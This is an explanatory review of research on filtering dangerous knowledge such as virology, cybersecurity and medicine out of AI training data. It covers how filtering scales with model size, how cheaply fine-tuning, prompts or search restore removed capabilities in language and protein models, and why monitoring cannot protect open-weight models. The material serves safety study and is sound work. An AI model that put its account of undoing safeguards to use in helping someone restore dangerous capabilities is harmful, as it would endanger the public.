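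## How the effects change as models grow

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, so a passing mention that teaches a small model nothing may be enough to teach a large one. Dangerous text that slips past a filter should therefore matter more as models grow, and a filter that works in a small experiment could fail on a frontier model. But a large unfiltered model also learns more from virology papers than a small one does, so filtering them out removes more knowledge. That would make the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen with size.

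Both expectations could be right, each over a different range of sizes. Two studies trained filtered language models at several sizes and found that the gap widened as the models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters in one study and 5 billion in the other. The evidence for the opposite view is less direct.

### Why leakage might matter more

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues held the share of invented biographies fixed and varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The smaller models memorized almost none of the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%. This threshold was higher when the biographies were rarer.

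The measured threshold frequency is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, which gives a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to learn a fact despite filtering. A filter that removes 99% of the mentions of a fact makes it 100 times rarer, so the smallest model that can learn it becomes 100^(1/1.15), or about 55, times larger. If a model with 1 billion parameters could only just learn a fact from unfiltered text, a model with 55 billion could learn it from the filtered text. This assumes that models learn real facts the same way they learn invented biographies, and that the fact's share of the text stays the same as training sets grow.

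Research on quality filtering suggests a similar trend. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the best 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web collection. The strictest filter gave the highest accuracy when compute was scarce, but lighter filters overtook it as compute increased. The shift was much more gradual when training increased but model size stayed fixed, so size itself seems to matter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further and concludes that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter for quality at all. Junk text hurt models trained with little compute, but large models did as well with it as without it when given enough training.

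These two studies are about low-quality text rather than dangerous text. Their results may mean that large models can learn from material that small ones can't use, in which case a filter that misses some dangerous text would be less effective for larger models. The results may instead mean that large models are better at ignoring low-quality text, which would have little bearing on the effect of dangerous text that a filter misses.

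### Medicine, up to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford trained four series of models, one on unfiltered data as a baseline and one with each of their three filters. Each series ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse than the baselines in medicine, and the gap widened with model size. At the largest size, the compute slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

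To calculate a slowdown, they plotted each baseline's loss on medical papers against the compute used to train it, with both axes logarithmic, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. They then found the point on the line where a baseline would have the same loss as the filtered model. If the filtered model's loss L lies between the losses L₁ and L₂ of two baselines trained with compute C₁ and C₂, the matching compute C is given by

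log C = log C₁ + (log C₂ − log C₁) × (log L₁ − log L) / (log L₁ − log L₂)

Suppose baselines trained with 1 and 10 units of compute have losses of 3.2 and 2.8, and a filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.0. The last fraction in the formula is 0.48, so the matching compute is 10^0.48, or about 3 units. The slowdown is 100 / 3, or about 33.

These numbers can be enormous even when the losses are fairly close. If the baseline's loss follows a power law with exponent α, then

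filtered loss / unfiltered loss = slowdown^α

For example, if the exponent is 0.05, a slowdown of 30 means the filtered model's loss is 19% higher than the baseline's, and a slowdown of 7,000 means it is 56% higher. The second slowdown is more than 200 times the first, but the gap in loss is only about three times as large.

It may be more intuitive to think in terms of model size. Compute grows with roughly the square of size in these series, so the largest document-filtered model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters would. With token removal, the equivalent is an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rest on extrapolation. (The team also trained a 13-million-parameter model for a classifier, which would cover the gap if they used one like it as a baseline.)

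The evidence that the gap widens is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure. As compute increased, loss on medical papers fell more slowly for the filtered models than for the baselines, and this comparison requires no extrapolation.

### Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues covered a wider range of model sizes, with seven from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to model size and kept each of the four specialist subjects at about 0.25% of the general text. In these runs, the filtered model kept virology and lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

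The table gives the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues published for the filtered models, and the slowdowns that follow from them.

| Parameters | General tokens | General text | Virology (kept) | Removed subjects, average | Slowdown on removed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.665 | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.581 | 1.7 |
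| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.540 | 1.9 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 0.937 | 0.885 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.491 | 2.0 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.427 | 2.3 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.977 | 1.006 | 0.419 | 2.4 |

The ratio for the removed subjects fell at every step, while the ratios for general text and virology stayed close to 1. But the drop between 2 billion and 5 billion parameters was very small, and the team trained only one filtered model at each of those sizes, so it is hard to tell whether the trend is levelling off. Even if the trend continues, it is slow. Making the model 100 times larger raised the slowdown from 1.5 to 2.4, and at that rate making it another 100 times larger would raise the slowdown to only about 3.8.

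The slowdowns of 2.4 and 7,000 are not directly comparable, because the two teams calculated them differently and removed different amounts of text. Roland's three removed subjects made up less than 1% of the text, far less than medicine did in Rathi and Radford's collection, so training on them gave the baseline less of an advantage. Rathi and Radford also removed non-medical tokens from their medical test papers, so their measurement focused on the words that the filter should affect.

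The ratio also varies widely between subjects. Roland and colleagues give separate figures at 800 million parameters for a related method, which stores each subject in a removable part of the network and had almost the same average ratio as filtering. The ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp has an unusual notation that a model is unlikely to learn from other text, while ordinary web pages and computer science papers probably cover much of the content of security papers. For a developer worried about hacking, the cybersecurity ratio is therefore more relevant than the average.

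Lisp can't account for all of the widening, however. The related method's average across the three subjects was 0.420 at 5 billion parameters, so even if the ratio for Lisp had fallen to zero, the other two would have averaged 0.63, down from about 0.70 at 800 million.

### Falling behind while still improving

A filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one and still become more capable every time it grows. Slowdowns and compute ratios measure only the gap between the two, so a widening gap does not mean that the filtered model stays harmless.

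Suppose that the unfiltered and filtered models start with the same loss on virology papers and then follow different power laws:

unfiltered loss = 4 × C^(−0.09)

filtered loss = 4 × C^(−0.06)

Here C is training compute, measured in multiples of what the smallest model used. The table shows what happens as it increases.

| Training compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Slowdown | Compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one |
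|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1.15 | 1.75 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.62 | 1.15 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The slowdown alone is a misleading measure of the filter's effectiveness. It grows tenfold with each row, yet the filtered model in the last row is as good at virology as the unfiltered model in the row above. If an unfiltered model becomes dangerous at a loss of 1.15, the filter delays the danger until developers use 1,000 times as much compute, but does not prevent it.

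The same holds for any pair of curves of this kind. If the exponents are α for the unfiltered models and β for the filtered ones, and both start from the same loss, then

slowdown = C^(1 − β/α)

matching unfiltered compute = C^(β/α)

The slowdown keeps growing as long as β is smaller than α. The filtered model also keeps improving unless β is zero, which would mean that extra training on the remaining text did not help at all with the missing subject.

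Neither study found anything like that. Rathi and Radford report a smaller but nonzero exponent for medicine in their filtered models. Roland and colleagues state that their bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. On average, their largest filtered model matched the 5-billion-parameter baseline 42% of the way through the baseline's training, after about 42 billion tokens. The unfiltered model with 2 billion parameters trained on only about 40 billion tokens in total. The larger filtered model therefore probably predicts security and nuclear physics papers at least as well as the smaller unfiltered one, although Lisp is likely to be an exception.

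Some of this improvement is harmless. A larger model predicts the ordinary words in a virology paper better, which lowers the average loss even if the model has learned no virology. The filtered model could also improve quickly on general science and then stop, because the remaining text lacks the facts that filtering removed, and a power law would no longer fit well after that. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data, with more text than any model in either scaling study, and these models still did no better than guessing on the cloze biology test. But they trained filtered models of only one size, so their result doesn't show whether a larger one would do better than chance.

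Slight evidence suggests that larger models get some grasp of a subject despite the filter. Rathi and Radford tested how well a simple classifier could distinguish medical tokens from others, using only a model's internal activity. The small token-filtered models did worse than the baselines, but the difference shrank as models grew. However, recognising that a word is medical is much easier than knowing what it means.

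### How the trend could reverse

So far the gap has widened, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could start to close in much larger models, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. The compute ratio for the removed subject would fall as models grew and then rise again. This could happen if a sufficiently capable model learned a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples that a user or a search tool put in the prompt.

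In Roland's scaling runs, brief training on about half a million tokens from each removed subject raised the average compute ratio by 0.386 in the smallest filtered model and by 0.030 in the largest. This seems to contradict the idea that larger models learn more from small samples, but the comparison is uneven because the sample was a far smaller share of what the largest model had missed. The smallest baseline had trained on about 2.4 million tokens of each subject and the largest on about 250 million. The sample also stayed the same size, whereas a leak would normally grow with the training set.

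The team came closer to testing leakage in a separate experiment at 400 million parameters, in which they hid the labels of half the training data. The filter missed half the text on each removed subject, and the compute ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.50 for the filtered model of the same size in the scaling runs, which used complete labels. The two figures average over slightly different sets of subjects, but they suggest that letting half the text through undid about 70% of the filter's effect. The team ran this experiment at only one size, so the result doesn't show whether a leak does more harm in a larger model.

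Better filters would reduce the leak, but they may be harder to make for larger models. Rathi and Radford relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling. This could matter for text that teaches a dangerous skill without naming it, though perhaps not for a subject as recognisable as virology. Small differences between filters may also matter more for larger models. Token classifiers trained on coarser labels had a slight disadvantage, which grew as the filtered models got larger.

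O'Brien's filtered models could already answer difficult biology questions when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A more capable model could presumably do the same with longer and more difficult material, and might need less of it. One reader commenting on an online post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether removing knowledge would still be useful once models could work it out again for themselves. Someone replied that it would, because a developer could watch for large amounts of virology in the prompt and step in before the model gave dangerous instructions.

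Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about a dangerous task at length in writing, which would give monitoring software more to detect. Both arguments are plausible for a model that runs on the developer's computers. They don't hold for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without monitoring.

### What would reveal a reversal

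The most direct test would be to repeat the missing-label experiment at several model sizes with smaller leaks. An experimenter could put back 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the removed text and train a model of each size on each version. If leakage matters more in larger models, models with a 1% leak would begin to catch up with the unfiltered baseline at some size, while models with no leak would keep falling behind. Five sizes would require 20 filtered models and five baselines, plus any repeats with different random seeds.

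It would also help to test facts individually. The experimenter would count how often each fact appears in the filtered text, and compare facts that appear never, once and ten times. If larger models improved only on facts the filter had missed, a better filter should help. If they also improved on facts that never appeared, they would have to be inferring them or guessing from related knowledge, and better filtering of direct statements would make little difference.

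To measure learning from the prompt, the experimenter could test every filtered model with no help, with a few worked examples and with whole papers, and record how much of the gap each kind of help closes. As models grow, the gap without help might keep widening even if a single paper becomes enough to close it.

These tests would need to measure performance on tasks as well as loss. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of Roland's study, acknowledges that the study measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. A model could predict security papers poorly overall and still learn the one technique an attacker needs. The experimenter should also report absolute scores, because a developer has to know whether a model can do something dangerous, not only how far it is behind another model.

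Even the results of a careful study of this kind would have to be extrapolated a long way to frontier models. Each of O'Brien's models took about 640 chip-days to train. A frontier run of two months on 100,000 chips, within the range Bengio and colleagues give, would take 6 million chip-days. That is over 9,000 times as many, and the chips would probably be faster. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a similar estimate is possible for the largest filtered models in the two scaling studies.

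| Study | Largest filtered model | Training tokens | Compute of a frontier run, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | about 36 billion | about 500,000 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | about 100 billion | about 70,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | about 9,000 |

Roland's seven model sizes span a factor of about 10,000 in compute, and extrapolating the curve from the largest of them to the frontier would cover an even larger factor. Rathi and Radford call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters. Training a filtered model of 70 billion parameters on a suitable amount of text would take about 26 times as much compute as one of O'Brien's models, and a frontier run would take several hundred times more than that.

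## How easily a removed capability comes back

A model that does badly on a virology test may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Further training can show which is the case. If a little training restores the ability, the model probably already had the knowledge, whereas a model that needs a large amount of text about the subject lacked most of it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further.

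### Hidden or absent

Unlearning is an attempt to erase knowledge from a finished model, usually by training it to do badly on the subject to be forgotten and normally on everything else. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a typical result for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored 64.8% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning and 38.9% afterwards. After 25 steps of further training, each of which updates the parameters once, it scored 61.0%.

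The extra training used only 100 examples, too few to teach the model most of the biology it had apparently lost, so the knowledge must have been there already. A newer unlearning method in the same paper slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

In a stricter test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain almost nothing about the missing subject. Models treated with circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models did not improve. General articles can hardly teach virology, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place.

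When the team interfered directly with the filtered models' internal activity, scores on the multiple-choice questions rose surprisingly far, but scores on the cloze version did not. If the interference had brought out hidden knowledge, both scores should have risen. The team suspects that the interference made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in multiple-choice tests, which seems the more likely explanation.

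### How much text it takes

O'Brien's team then trained the filtered models on the WMDP papers, the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). Scores rose somewhat, but the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and the longest comparable test the team found in previous work was 3,000 steps.

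O'Brien's team describe their models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same figure as the most training needed to recover the lost performance, so it is less clear what happens at the end of those steps. In either case, 305 million tokens is a small amount compared with what the filter removed. If about 1% of the pretraining text was relevant, as estimated earlier, the unfiltered baseline had trained on some 5 billion relevant tokens.

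In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with and without its biology articles. They then measured how much further training on biology a model needed to predict biology text as well as the unfiltered baseline. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one also trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles needed 92 million. A model trained on the biology articles and then made to unlearn biology needed 13 million.

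The full collection contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). To regain the capability, the filtered models needed roughly two-thirds as much biology as the baseline was trained on, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth of the baseline's amount.

Rathi and Radford ran a similar comparison for medicine with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their unlearning method, RMU, pushes a model's internal activity on medical text towards a random pattern while keeping it steady on other text. The table shows how much more text filtered models needed to regain the removed capability than models treated after training. O'Brien's team used circuit breaking as the post-training method, and the other two studies used RMU.

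| Study | Parameters | What was filtered | Text needed, as a multiple of the post-training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents | More than 10 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles | 6.5 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology and related articles | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Documents | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Tokens, by masking | 3 |
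| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Tokens, by removal | 13 |

The 1.5 for document filtering matters as much as the more striking 13, because it is far below what the other two teams found for the same kind of filter. Leakage may explain part of the gap. Rathi and Radford's document filter left many stray medical tokens in the data, so their models had already learned some medicine. O'Brien's word list covered a narrower subject and removed anything close to it. The teams also used different tests and post-training methods, and these multiples depend on how good the unlearning was as well as on the filter.

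Token removal probably lasts longest because it leaves the model with the most to learn, including the medical vocabulary itself.

Before any further training, the unlearned model looked safest because its loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal. Most of this difference vanished within a few steps of further training, while the filtered models improved gradually. A developer who compared only the initial scores would have chosen unlearning, even though it was the first safeguard to fail.

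Isolation, in which the developer deletes the part of the network that holds knowledge of a subject, seems to remove that knowledge rather than hide it. Shilov's team found that an isolated model needed 92 million tokens of training to recover the knowledge, as many as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, even though the isolated model had trained on all the biology articles. Some of its resistance to recovery came from being slightly worse at everything. In the later stages, it resisted no better than a model that was trained on less strictly filtered data and started with equal general ability.

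### Recovery in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover medical knowledge, whether data filtering or unlearning had removed it. The share fell faster for the unlearned models, so the advantage of filtering grew with model size. Because larger models use far more training compute, a smaller share can still be more compute in total.

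Roland and colleagues also saw less recovery in larger filtered models, but they trained every model on the same half-million tokens, so the larger ones got back a smaller share of the text they had missed. Their comparison with unlearning is more informative because every model in it had 800 million parameters. One unlearning method, which trains the model to be maximally uncertain about forget-domain text, gave low scores at first, but training on the half-million tokens reversed most of the effect, while the same training restored much less of the capability in the filtered models.

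Roland's team say this test models an attacker with limited resources. They expect even filtered models to partly recover the capability if an attacker has much more text or compute.

### A few dollars of computing

The main objection to calling filtered models tamper-resistant is that 10,000 steps of training is cheap. Maiwald's team estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien's team reported a training time of about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which Maiwald's team take to cover all four training runs in each test. One run would then take at most 10 chip-hours and cost at most $50, at $5 per chip-hour.

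The original wording could also mean 17 hours for each run, which would raise the cost to $170. But a simple check supports the lower figure. Training one of these models on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 chip-hours, so at the same speed 305 million tokens would take about 9. Whichever reading is right, an attacker would spend about as much as on a pair of running shoes. (Maiwald's team found a similarly low cost, under $80, for their largest protein model.)

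O'Brien's team acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Making an attack ten or a hundred times longer is therefore a real scientific result about what knowledge the model contains, but a weak deterrent if the attacker needs only more computing time.

A better attack than those tested could also recover the knowledge sooner. O'Brien's team point out that an experiment like theirs shows only what the attacks they tried can achieve. Someone with a particular aim might also need only a small part of a subject, whereas the experiments measured average performance across hundreds of questions or thousands of papers.

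An attacker would not need to restore a removed capability if an equally capable unfiltered model were available. The *Deep Ignorance* models are weaker than other open-weight models of their size, so their resistance to having the capability restored has little practical value in itself. Filtering would protect more if all developers of the strongest open-weight models did it.

### Whether good data is scarce

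O'Brien's team reply that an attacker would be short of good text rather than computing power. They cite the $200,000 cost of WMDP and suggest that collecting the text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts.

The argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 is a poor estimate of an attacker's costs. It covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, and it includes writing thousands of test questions, which an attacker would not need. The biology documents are published papers from PubMed, a public index of medical research. However, the most dangerous knowledge may not be in published papers, and the cost of making a harmless collection is weak evidence of how hard that knowledge is to get.

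None of these language-model experiments tested the reply, because each team gave the filtered models nearly ideal text. O'Brien's team used the collection that had supplied some of the test questions, Rathi and Radford trained and tested on medical papers, and Shilov's team used Wikipedia articles on the subject of its test. The results show how quickly a model recovers when someone has already found suitable text, but not how much longer it would take with a carelessly chosen collection, or whether it would recover at all.

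An experiment on a harmless subject could measure how much protection scarce data offers. Several groups of people, from beginners to specialists, would each get a fixed budget to collect training data on the subject, and the experimenter would train a copy of the same filtered model on each collection. If the beginners' collections worked almost as well as the specialists', scarce data would offer little protection.

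Filtering also produces a collection of the relevant text, because the removed documents are all gathered together. O'Brien's team released their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. A developer who filters for safety would have to guard those documents about as carefully as the model itself.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also use knowledge it didn't learn in training if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien's filtered models did this when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand text. Shilov's team expect models whose dangerous knowledge has been isolated and deleted to have the same weakness.

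This matters for models with web search, which can find documents that were filtered out of their training data and add them to their own prompts. The protection that remains depends on whether the information is online and whether the model can find it. A model that knows little virology might not know what to search for, or might not notice that a source is wrong. O'Brien's experiment could not test how well a model finds and judges sources, because the team supplied the right abstract each time.

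O'Brien's team replies that people could search for the information themselves. That is a good reply when the answer is in one readable document. It is weaker when someone would have to find twenty papers, reconcile them and work out which details matter, because a capable model could save a beginner months of work. The team's test does not settle how much a model would help in that case. They had asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract in hand, so the test measured simple reading rather than the harder work of combining sources.

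With an open-weight model, the user controls the search tool, so any protection has to be in the model itself. Circuit breaking, which stopped models from using the abstracts, also made filtered models harder to attack with worked examples in the prompt. But when O'Brien's team trained the models on the missing papers and then gave them the abstracts, every combination of safeguards failed.

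## Experiments on models of proteins and genomes

Models of proteins and genomes largely avoid two problems with experiments on language models. Text filters miss some dangerous passages and remove many harmless ones, and a language model with extensive knowledge of virology costs too much to train dozens of times. Protein and genome models are also a concern in themselves, because they could help someone design a dangerous virus and developers usually release their weights.

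### What the models learn from

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, each standing for one of about 20 kinds of amino acid. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Evolution tends to eliminate proteins that don't work, so the surviving ones contain information about which changes a protein can tolerate. A model that predicts hidden letters well has learned some of this information. Genome models learn in much the same way from DNA, which has four letters.

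The species labels in public databases let an experimenter remove almost all viral data. Some remains because viruses leave copies of their genes in the organisms they infect, so a protein listed as bacterial may have come from a virus.

Laboratory measurements also provide tests that a model can't pass by using test-taking tricks. The main drawback is that protein models don't reason in writing, so experiments on them provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could work out facts missing from its training data.

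### Twenty-three models and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions published the most complete experiment on 26 October 2026. They copied the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes: 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Their full training set had about 49.5 million proteins. They used four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did.

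| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any organism with cell nuclei | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and close relatives of their proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team trained 23 models, one for every combination of size and training set except the two narrowest filters at 3 billion parameters. It used a single random seed for each, so its significance tests account for variation between test proteins but not between training runs.

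The simplest of the three tests is cross-entropy loss on proteins that no model had trained on.

Another test is whether a model can predict the effects of mutations. Laboratories make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. The model never sees these measurements. It scores a variant by how plausible the new amino acid looks in that position compared with the original:

score = log p(new amino acid | rest of protein) − log p(original amino acid | rest of protein)

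The team then compared the model's ranking of the variants with the laboratory's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged the correlation over 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

The last test is about protein shape. Amino acids that are far apart in the chain can touch once the protein folds. The team trained a simple classifier on 20 non-viral proteins to identify these pairs from the model's internal activity.

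### What the models lost

The table shows how filtering changed performance on viral proteins. The middle column gives the further rise in loss when the filter also removed close relatives.

| Parameters | Rise in loss, all viruses removed | Further rise, relatives also removed | Change in mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.001 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
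| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The damage to performance on viral proteins grew with every increase in model size, a pattern also seen in language models. The drop in mutation prediction was statistically significant only for the two largest models. On the shape test, removing all viruses from the training data lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

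Loss on non-viral proteins hardly changed, and precision on the shape test for those proteins rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points in the two largest models.

The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while that of the filtered models, which were trained without viruses, rose by 0.071. The filtered models' gain was 36% as large, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). On non-viral mutations, it was 99% as large.

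Longer training would probably widen the gap further. In the 650-million-parameter models, the widest filter raised viral loss by 0.058 after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000, when the team stopped training. The original ESM-2 was trained for 500,000 steps.

### One family accounts for most of the effect

Most of the damage was to proteins of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, these proteins accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss on viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. On mutation prediction, the correlation fell by 0.342 over six sets of retrovirus measurements. It fell by 0.294 for flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue, but this could be chance because there were only three sets. For the influenza family, it fell by 0.018 over nine sets.

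Maiwald and colleagues point out that their unfiltered models predict retroviruses better than any other family. Filtering tended to reduce performance more on families that the unfiltered models predicted better. ESM-2 is a relatively weak model of viral proteins, so filtering might reduce a stronger model's performance more.

The average is a questionable measure of safety because the effect varied widely between viruses. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses from the training data raised loss by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.070 on proteins from viruses on those lists and 0.008 on those from influenza A. The influenza figure may be too low because, to keep the tests fair, the team had removed near-copies of many influenza proteins from every training set, including the baseline's.

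The concentration in one family also affects the comparison between filters. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but increased viral loss only 1.6 times as much (by 0.161 against 0.102). Even the narrowest filter removed the retroviruses, which was enough to cause most of the increase. The ratio would be very different for viruses that infect bacteria.

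### What permitted proteins teach about viruses

The widest filter removed about 1.9 million proteins that resemble viral ones but are not labeled viral in the database. A label-based filter would keep all of them. In the smallest models, removing them made no measurable difference. Removing them accounted for 22% of the widest filter's effect on viral loss at 650 million parameters and 33% at 3 billion.

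This is some of the best evidence that larger models learn more about the forget domain from related innocuous data. However, some of those proteins may come from viral genes that were incorporated into other organisms' genomes, and learning from them would be leakage rather than transfer.

Transfer between virus families seems to be weak. When the team removed only some families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, and its loss on the others changed little. The model evidently learned each family mostly from that family's own proteins.

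How much transfers also depends on the task. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it functions. This makes sense because the same physics holds all proteins together, while a viral protein's function may have no equivalent outside viruses. The comparison is not exact, though, because the two sets of tests used different proteins.

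The team also trained the filtered models further on data that the filter allowed. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter to rank mutations, using 122 sets of laboratory measurements on non-viral proteins. Its correlation on unseen viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered baseline had scored about 0.257 without this extra training, so training on non-viral measurements closed 63% of the gap.

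The same training also improved the baseline. When both models had it, the gap between them shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth, so much of what the filtered model gained was probably skill at ranking mutations in general. The 63% figure is more useful for judging how capable the filtered model can become, while the reduction of about a fifth is a better guide to how much virus-specific knowledge it still lacked. The filtered model gained less on 16 other sets of viral measurements unrelated to the training data, where it closed 33% of the original gap.

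### Recovery for under $80

To restore the missing ability, the team trained filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins for up to 5,000 steps. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered baseline of the same size. The table shows how much compute recovery took for models trained with the widest filter, with recovery measured by loss on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses. Compute is in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of calculations, and is given in ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

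| Parameters | Further training, in tokens | Compute | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Up to 0.13 billion | Under 0.04 | Under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.26 to 0.39 billion | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.92 to 1.05 billion | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.79 to 1.31 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The highest figure, $79, is therefore for viruses that mostly don't threaten people. More worrying abilities cost less to recover. At 650 million parameters, loss on listed pathogens recovered for less than $6, and loss on other human-infecting viruses for at most about $2. Recovering mutation prediction in the largest model took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which cost at most about $25.

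Recovery slightly raised the loss on non-viral data, by 0.011 to 0.026 at 650 million parameters. Even after average performance had recovered, performance on the mutation measurements for some proteins stayed below the baseline, by at most 0.136.

Unlike the costs in the language-model experiments, these don't depend on the doubtful assumption that an attacker already has good data. They exclude finding and preparing the sequences, but most of the sequences are in public databases with labels attached. Developers can use those labels to filter the sequences out of training data, but an attacker can use them just as easily to find the sequences and undo the filtering.

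### Do larger models need a larger or smaller share?

Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. Maiwald's team found the opposite. Their 150-million-parameter model needed about 0.1% of its pretraining tokens and the 650-million one about 0.3%. (The ranges for the two largest models overlap, so the trend may stop there.)

The team had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn more from each step. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more tokens.

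The conflict may arise largely because the teams calculated recovery as a share of different amounts of training data. Maiwald's team trained every model on 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. If Maiwald's team had kept 315 billion tokens for the largest model and reduced the others in proportion to model size, the 150-million-parameter model would have had about 16 billion tokens and the 650-million-parameter model about 68 billion. If each model still needed as many tokens to recover, the shares would be roughly 2%, 1.4% and 0.3% from the smallest of these three models to the largest, which is the trend that Rathi and Radford saw.

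This is inconclusive, because a model trained on less text would also have had a smaller gap to close. Someone would have to train the same models both ways to find out. For now, the absolute cost is more useful to a developer than the share, and it clearly rose with size in the protein models.

### Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers have already released models whose training data was filtered this way. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes an open version of ESM3, a model that can design proteins, trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. The company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Maiwald's team cite the ESM3 developers' finding that the filtering made the model substantially worse at mutation prediction for viral proteins but did little harm to its performance elsewhere.

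Evo 2 is a genome model that predicts the next letter of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion letters. The team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with cell nuclei, including humans) from the training data but kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes badly, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results.

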